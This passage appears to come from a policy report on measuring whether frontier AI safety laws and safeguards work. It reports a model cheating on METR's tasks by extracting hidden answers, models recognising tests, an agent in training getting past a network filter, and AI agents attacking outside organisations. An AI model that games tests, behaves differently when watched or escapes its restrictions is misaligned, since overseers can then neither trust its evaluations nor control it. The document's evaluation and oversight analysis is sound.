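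Academic papers have similar omissions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off, and that 18.4% of full-text papers gave the test date. It proposes a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, which journals and funders could enforce.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

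Sol kept cheating. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the result depended on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
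|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, although all of them come from the same model and runs. METR considers none of these values robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

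The scoring rule could also create or hide a safeguard's effect. Suppose a company adds a monitor that stops cheating attempts. If testers count cheating as success, the model's score will drop sharply once the monitor is on, and the monitor will seem to have made the model much less capable. If they count cheating as failure, the score may hardly change, and the monitor will seem to do nothing. The share of runs in which the model cheats successfully is a better measure of the monitor's effect. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat, so testers should use the same wording with and without the monitor.

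METR is unusually open in its post about who controlled the test. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. It also says readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A report that described METR only as "an independent evaluator" would have left out these details.

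### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model selects to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

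ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. Those runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, so it is fairer to compare along the rows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the harness alone accounts for 36 points. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figures, but ARC Prize's own runs show an effect in the same direction.

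News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points over Sol instead of 92.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other harness to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools. According to the International Network's best-practice document, testers should always score answers the same way, but may need to set up each model differently when they want to know the most it can do.

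A test that compares a model with the safeguard on and off should use the same harness (the software around the model) in both conditions, preferably the one that makes the model as capable as a real attacker could make it. A company that measured danger with a weak harness and sold the product with a strong one could report a risk below its own threshold even if the product exceeded it. It could also make the safeguard look effective by changing the harness when it switches the safeguard on.

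### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an AI agent breaks its restrictions in 10% of real tasks, and a safeguard halves that to 5%. Suppose also that the agent recognises 80% of tests and never breaks its restrictions in those. Testers would then see violations in about 2% of runs without the safeguard and 1% with it. With 300 runs in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction would run from about −0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, so the test could not rule out that the safeguard has no effect.

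The on/off comparison can also overstate a safeguard's effect. If the safeguard is extra training, the model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble tests, and the comparison would then show a large improvement that disappears in real use. A filter outside the model is less prone to this problem because it checks text the same way whether or not the model detects a test. However, a model that has information about the filter might word its output to get past it.

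METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment. It found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By this reasoning, even the fall from 48% to 0% in OpenAI's test is hard to interpret without more evidence. It may well reflect better judgement, but a model that recognised the test would also score 0%. METR thinks that ordinary pre-release testing can't distinguish between these explanations and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

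The EU Code requires signatories to minimise deception by the model during tests. Testers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or check whether the model behaves differently when told it is being tested. Neither method can prove that a model did not detect the test.

### Training for the exam

Companies can also weaken a test by preparing for it. Engineers can fit a filter to known requests, as in the audit example, and a model's training data may include a benchmark's questions. The International Network notes that training on a benchmark's format can raise scores even if the training data doesn't include the questions. A law that attached penalties to one named test would give companies more reason to prepare for that test.

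Repeated attempts have a similar effect without any bad faith. If a company tests ten useless filters, each with 300 runs per condition, the chance that at least one will seem to work is roughly 22%. If it publishes only that result, readers will see an interval that convincingly suggests the filter works. STREAM therefore asks whether the testers set their thresholds before the test. The company should also report how many versions it tried.

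The usual remedy is to hold back test tasks so that developers can't train on them. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on held-back data, beginning with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But the tasks are hard to keep secret, because testing a model through a company's online service sends them to that company. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples this way within a year.

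Private test questions can also measure the wrong thing, and outsiders can't inspect them for mistakes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of AI developers, customers, funders and a regulator. In the simulation, private tests narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private versions rewarded. The simulation rests on many assumptions and its designers use it to generate hypotheses, so the result is a reason to check private tests against real outcomes, but it isn't evidence that private tests fail.

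### Outside replication and real use

If a second team repeats the on/off test and gets the same result, the first team's result is less likely to come from a mistake or a convenient choice. Replication is rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Of 181 groups of results that several organisations had reported, 94 (52%) contained differences larger than the paper's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to different settings, or to chance, since the threshold doesn't allow for sampling error.

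Besides a preserved copy of the model, the second team needs a way to switch the safeguard off, which only the developer can provide. The team should also write new requests, because flaws in a shared set would lead both teams to the same wrong result.

A company could introduce a new safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its accounts and compare the two halves, which would measure the safeguard's effect under real conditions. This is reasonable for a safeguard against spam, but no company should leave half its users without a filter against biological weapons to run an experiment. Serious misuse is also so rare that the comparison would usually show no difference. For a fair comparison, the company would need to detect misuse equally well in both halves.

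Running a new filter silently before letting it block requests is less risky, provided that the existing safeguards stay in place. The filter marks the requests it would have blocked, and staff review a sample to see how many were harmful. They also need to review a random sample of the unmarked requests to estimate how many harmful ones the filter misses. Even then, the figures come from users who don't know about the filter, and some of them will change their behaviour once it starts blocking them.

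## How could a change be attributed to a rule?

A test can show that a filter halves successful attacks, but not whether the company would have installed the filter without a law. To find out, researchers usually look at similar companies or places that the law doesn't cover. There are very few of these for the frontier AI laws, so the standard methods will probably reveal less about these laws than about most other regulation.

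### Subtracting everyone else's progress

Difference-in-differences compares the change among companies that a rule covers with the change among companies that it doesn't:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Suppose a rule tells large developers to have outsiders test their models before release.

| Average outside tests per release | Before | After | Change |
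|---|---|---|---|
| Covered companies | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Uncovered companies | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Estimated effect | | | +1 |

The covered companies added three tests per release, but the uncovered ones added two without being required to. If the covered companies would have added two anyway, the rule caused one extra test per release.

The method's key assumption is that, without the rule, the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers can't check this directly, but they can check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the rule, and often they weren't. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) tried four designs that used ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the event, and three of them failed this check.

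### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban later that month. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, which gave economists a comparison group. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after.

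The study found that the ChatGPT ban had no significant overall effect on output. Its main estimate is compatible with anything from about 4% less activity to 9% more. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), had a very different main finding, that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in those two days. That version covered about 8,000 users, none of them in Spain, and measured output by software releases, which are rare. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the same ban, found an immediate 8.7% drop in productivity.

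These estimates measure different things for different people, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But an evaluator who could pick the measure after seeing the results could report a large effect, a small one or none.

Changes were also much easier to attribute to the ban than they would be to a safety law. The ban came suddenly, applied in one country and affected something that many people do every day. SB 53 was public for months before it took effect, developers tend to sell the same model everywhere, and the disasters it is meant to prevent are very rare.

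### Three start dates, the same companies

When places adopt similar laws at different times, later adopters can serve as a comparison for earlier ones. American election laws come close to this. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated election content or require labels on it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) used detection software to estimate how much AI-generated material 12,977 candidates had put on their websites, in their emails and on X.

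In one of their models, which adjusted for party, funding and a few other factors, candidates in states with a ban had about 15% more AI content than candidates in states without a law. The difference disappeared in another model, which compared each state with itself before its law took effect and with other states in the same year. That model's estimate was −0.018 on a transformed scale, with a 95% interval from −0.059 to 0.023. The states that passed bans may already have had more AI content before the bans.

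Federal candidates used slightly less AI content under a law (−0.035, with an interval from −0.064 to −0.005), but that was only one of four comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. Gueorguieva and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour. The outcome they measured is also much broader than the laws, most of which concern only "materially deceptive" content in the last few months before an election, so a law could have stopped every deepfake while barely changing the total.

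A frontier developer operates in every state, unlike a political candidate, who runs in only one. When New York's duties begin in January 2027, the large developers they bind will already have been under California's law for a year, and Illinois will then bind largely the same companies. The different dates therefore don't give researchers a comparison group of companies that no law covers. At best, researchers can use the dates to study what each state adds, such as New York's 72-hour deadline or the Illinois audit, but each addition applies to every covered company from the same day.

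*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) has the same difficulty within one company, where a mandate to use AI applied to all developers from the same date. Developers started using the tools at different times, so the study could estimate what happened when someone started using AI, but it doesn't estimate a separate effect of the mandate. Researchers could similarly learn what happens when an AI company starts using outside testers, but they would not know how many companies started because of SB 53.

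### When the comparison group changes too

A law can also affect companies far outside its territory. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applies to any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

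Janßen and colleagues conclude that "the world lacks untreated regions" and that developers outside Europe therefore cannot serve as an unaffected comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 37.7% to 50%. A researcher who assumed that the law had not affected developers in those countries would conclude that it had little effect on exits.

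The researchers relied on other evidence. The number of apps leaving Google's store jumped from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 just after the law took effect. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts, were nearly twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't (29.7% against 15.6%). Google had removed intrusive apps under its own policies, but it did so well before the jump or long after it. New apps also became about half as common in Apple's store. The researchers surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

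This evidence is less conclusive than a comparison with unaffected apps would be, but together it strongly suggests that the law caused most of the exits. The evidence that the law improved privacy is weaker. The share of new apps requesting sensitive permissions fell by 6.5 percentage points, but by only 2.3 points after the researchers adjusted for a decline that began before the law.

An evaluator of SB 53 could look for similar patterns, such as larger changes in the practices the law mentions than in others. The evaluator would have far less data, because there are only a few developers and outsiders can't observe a cancelled training run the way they can see a product removed from a public shop.

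### One company among eight

If no single company closely matches the one covered by the rule, researchers can blend several into a synthetic control, weighted to closely track the covered company before the rule. Suppose a blend of 60% company A and 40% company B matches the covered company's testing record for 2024 and 2025. After the rule, A runs five outside tests per release and B runs ten, so the blend predicts 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 tests. If the covered company runs nine, the estimated effect is two additional tests per release.

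This assumes that the blend would have kept tracking the developer without the rule, and that the rule didn't affect A or B. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the method to study how Italians got around the ChatGPT ban. They found a significant rise in searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and in the use of the anonymity network Tor.

The method works badly for the largest companies. A weighted average can't exceed its highest component, so if the companies the rule doesn't cover each release at most three models a year, their average can't match a developer that releases ten.

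Having few companies to compare also limits how sure anyone can be about the effect. In a permutation test, researchers re-estimate the effect as if each of the other companies, in turn, were the covered one. The one-sided p-value is the share of all these assignments, including the real one, that produce an effect at least as large as the real one. With one covered company among eight, the lowest possible p-value is 1/8, or 0.125, even if that company changed more than all the others. Researchers conventionally look for 0.05 or less.

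| Covered | Total | Possible assignments | Lowest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 10 | 252 | 0.004 |

Collecting more data on each company may make the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't lower these floors. Only more companies, or a more even split between covered and uncovered ones, would do that.

A low floor doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how openly AI developers describe changes to their safety frameworks. It covered eight pairs of consecutive versions, three with a prose account of the changes and five with an itemised one (third row of the table). The share of changes that the accounts failed to identify differed by eight percentage points between the two kinds, and the test couldn't distinguish this from chance.

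The top row applies to the Italian ban, which affected one of the four countries in the later study. That study treats its users as separate observations, which gives much smaller p-values, but anything else that happened only in Italy that week would have affected thousands of those users at once. To address this, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis for two periods without a ban, including the week before Easter 2022, and found almost no significant effects in either.

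Even a p-value of 0.004 wouldn't settle whether SB 53 had worked. The test treats every group of five companies as equally likely to have been the covered group, but the law covers the biggest. The result might reflect a gap between big and small companies that was growing for other reasons.

### Just above $500 million

A legal threshold can provide a comparison by itself. A frontier developer with $510 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier AI framework, while one with $490 million doesn't have to. The two are probably similar in most other ways, so if safety practices improve sharply just above the threshold, the law is a likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that companies near the threshold can't choose which side they are on, and that nothing else relevant changes there.

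Companies can sometimes choose which side of a threshold they fall on. A developer approaching $500 million in annual revenue might delay a large sale until January, and any developer might end a training run just short of 10^26 operations. The laws count the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the duties by moving its model into a small subsidiary. A researcher can check for delayed sales and shortened training runs by counting the companies just above and just below each threshold. Finding twelve just below and three just above would suggest that some had stayed below it deliberately.

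There may be too few frontier developers near the threshold to compare, and fast-growing companies cross it quickly. If a company's annualised revenue doubles every year, it goes from $450 million to $550 million in about three and a half months. A company that expects to cross so soon has good reason to prepare its framework in advance, which would make any jump at the threshold harder to detect.

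All three states use the same revenue threshold, so a jump there couldn't show which state's law had caused it. The jump would also measure only the effect of the additional duties on large developers, since smaller ones must report incidents too. And the result would apply to companies with revenues of around $500 million, which may respond to a $1 million fine quite differently from OpenAI.

### Drawing lots

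Officials could draw lots to decide which companies face an inspection this year, so that companies can't choose their group. Any differences between the inspected and uninspected groups before the inspections start would then be due to chance. The comparison assumes that the inspections don't affect the uninspected companies.

Researchers should compare the groups as officials assigned them, even if some inspections never happen. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls the result the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a condition regardless of whether the participant took it up. A company that avoids inspection by stalling should therefore stay in the group assigned to inspection. Companies with something to hide are more likely to stall, and dropping them would make inspections look more effective than they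 are.

The Gujarat audit trial had 473 plants to divide between two groups. There are only a handful of AI companies, so it makes more sense to randomize commitments within each company. If five developers each have eight testable commitments, inspectors could check four from each developer, chosen at random, and later compare compliance on those 20 with compliance on the other 20. However, staff may improve compliance on all 40 once they know that inspectors are coming, which would be good for safety but would hide much of the effect.

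A phased introduction works in a similar way. A state could start a duty in January for half the companies, again chosen at random, and in July for the rest, then compare the two groups between those dates. The later group would have to carry on as normal until July, but companies that know the date might well change their behaviour earlier.

An existing schedule can sometimes replace a lottery. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studies how GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, affects the hiring of programmers. Companies that adopt such tools quickly may be growing anyway, so the study compares companies whose pre-scheduled contract reviews came earlier with those whose reviews came later. A regulator could make the same kind of comparison possible by setting inspection dates years ahead, without regard to how safe each company seemed.

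None of the three states randomly chooses which companies its duties apply to first. The attorneys general could still choose at random which frameworks to examine first, which would cost nothing and seems fairer than starting with whichever company is in the news.

### When the minimum is below what companies already do

A perfect study would find no effect if the rule demanded less than companies were already doing. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, proves this for a market in which one AI provider sells access to its model to several competing businesses. In a simplified version of the model, a business chooses its level of safety, x, to keep its total cost as low as possible:

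total cost = D ÷ x + λ × x

D reflects how much accidents cost the business, and λ is the price of a unit of safety. More safety means fewer accidents but a higher bill. The cheapest level is:

x = √(D ÷ λ)

If D is 10,000 and λ is 1, the business chooses 100 units, at a total cost of 200. A law that requires at least 80 units changes nothing, because dropping to 80 would raise the total cost to 205. A law that requires at least 120 makes the business add 20 units, which raises the total cost to about 203. The law's effect is the number of units by which the minimum exceeds 100, or zero if it doesn't. The full model gives the same answer for a minimum imposed on the AI provider.

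The model also implies that a minimum can force the provider to do more without making users safer. The businesses top up the provider's safety work with their own. Suppose the provider supplies 30 of the 100 units, and a law makes it supply 50. The businesses then cut their contribution from 70 to 50, and the total is still 100. A researcher who examined only the provider would report a gain of 20 units.

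This result probably applies to mistakes that customers can correct by training the model, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. It applies much less to the risks that SB 53 targets, because a travel agency can't prevent the theft of OpenAI's model weights. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement.

The market level can also change. If competition pushed it down to 60, a minimum of 80 that had had no effect for years would start to have one. A study that correctly found no effect in 2026 would therefore not show that the state could safely repeal the law in 2028.

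### Why did OpenAI stop training?

In August and September 2026, OpenAI repeatedly held back its most capable models, the kind of behaviour supporters of safety laws hope to see. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, stayed on hold until 28 August.

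In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering training and tool use by its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

News agencies gave different reasons for OpenAI's September pause in training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked it to incidents over the summer.

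SB 53 was in force throughout, so a supporter could credit it with all three decisions. There are at least four other candidates:

| Possible cause | Do the dates fit? | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | Yes, for all three decisions | The order to stop training, with its date and stated reasons |
| Internal tests | Yes, if the results came before the decision | Dated results, and the limits for release as written before the tests |
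| Government investigations | Partly: some began only in September | Investigators' letters, and when managers learned of them |
| SB 53 | Yes, but it had applied since January | Legal advice on whether carrying on would break the company's framework |
| Public pressure | Yes, though it grew over time | Board minutes, complaints from customers, drafts of announcements |

Dates can rule some causes out. The agent's escape on 20 September can't explain a pause in August, and neither can the Senate inquiry covered in Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), which opened in September. An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is harder to rule out. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

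SB 53 had applied since January, so it can't by itself explain why OpenAI paused in August and not in May. It could still have influenced how the company reacted to the attack. If OpenAI would have paused for ten days without the law and paused for fourteen with it, the law's effect was four days.

The duty to report incidents probably wasn't the reason, since the state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. A company's duty to follow its own framework is a more plausible reason, because a lawyer could have warned that further training would risk a fine. California didn't sue until November, but managers may have feared a lawsuit earlier.

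Other developers don't provide a clear comparison. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models had broken into outside organisations too, and it is also subject to SB 53. Isolating the law's effect would require a similar incident at a similar company that the law didn't cover.

Public evidence best supports the attack and the test results as causes, and SB 53 could have contributed anything from nothing to a good deal. OpenAI's explanation would help only a little, because a company has reasons to present a pause as voluntary. Records from the time would be better evidence, but the most relevant one may be a lawyer's memo, which OpenAI could probably keep confidential even in court.

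### What a few companies can still show

With so few companies, researchers will have to learn more about each one. The most useful internal records are ones that probably wouldn't exist if the law had made no difference. A press release about the importance of safety would exist either way. A dated engineering request to add a test "for SB 53" would be strong evidence, especially if earlier plans had left the test out.

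Published documents contain some evidence of this kind. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a list of changes, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. Zhu notes that the wording follows SB 53 almost verbatim, so the law clearly shaped that sentence. The wording doesn't show whether the law also changed how Anthropic tests models. To investigate that, an auditor could ask who decided on each new test, when and why.

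Comparing a company's promises on topics a rule covers with its promises on other topics helps rule out some other explanations. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks but not, for example, the labelling of AI-generated images. If a company's promises on catastrophic risk become firmer while its promises on labelling don't, higher revenue or a new chief executive is a less likely cause, because either one would probably have affected both sets of promises. An event like the Hugging Face attack would spoil this comparison, since it would draw attention to catastrophic risks and not to labelling.

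Illinois will allow another comparison in 2028, because its auditors must check whether companies follow their frameworks but not whether they report incidents on time. If record-keeping improves more for the audited duties, the audit is a plausible cause. Researchers would have to check that companies hadn't just moved staff from unaudited to audited work, because that would exaggerate the audit's benefit.

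Evaluators should also publish their predictions before a duty begins, to stop themselves from searching afterwards for a measure that makes the rule look effective. For New York, they might predict that the typical time between discovering an incident and reporting it will fall below three days in 2027, while the content of frameworks will hardly change because California already requires the same topics. If public pressure were the main cause of faster reporting, the frameworks should improve as well.

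Predictions need a baseline, and Zhu's collection of frameworks provides a good one. It holds 43 versions from twelve developers, with a digital fingerprint for each file. Zhu traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. If that trend would have continued without a law, a law that stopped it would have had an effect, even if it strengthened no commitments.

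An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person independently coded the commitments. A later study should therefore code the old and new versions together, with the same people and the same instructions. Researchers can also apply a law's criteria to documents that are older than the law. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, labels the documentation of a model that Mistral released in late 2023 as violating a passage of SB 53. Mistral didn't break the law, because SB 53 didn't exist yet, but labeling releases from before and after 2026 in the same way would show whether documentation had improved.

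The baseline has to include the documents themselves, because companies' own summaries omit too much. By a strict standard, the summaries did not identify 64% of the material changes Zhu found. Developers had also replaced nine files without changing the version number, and Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier texts of its compliance framework.

For New York's additional duties, the baseline year is 2026, when the large developers were already under California's law. For the Illinois audit, 2026 is also a safer baseline than 2027, because companies may be preparing for their auditors by then. The most valuable figures are internal, such as how long staff take to escalate an incident, how many hours they spend attacking each model before release, and how many known flaws remain unfixed. A company that doesn't want to publish these figures could deposit a dated, sealed copy with a university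 or an auditor. Researchers could open it after the duty had been in force for a year or two, and the company could not have revised its account of its earlier practices in the meantime.
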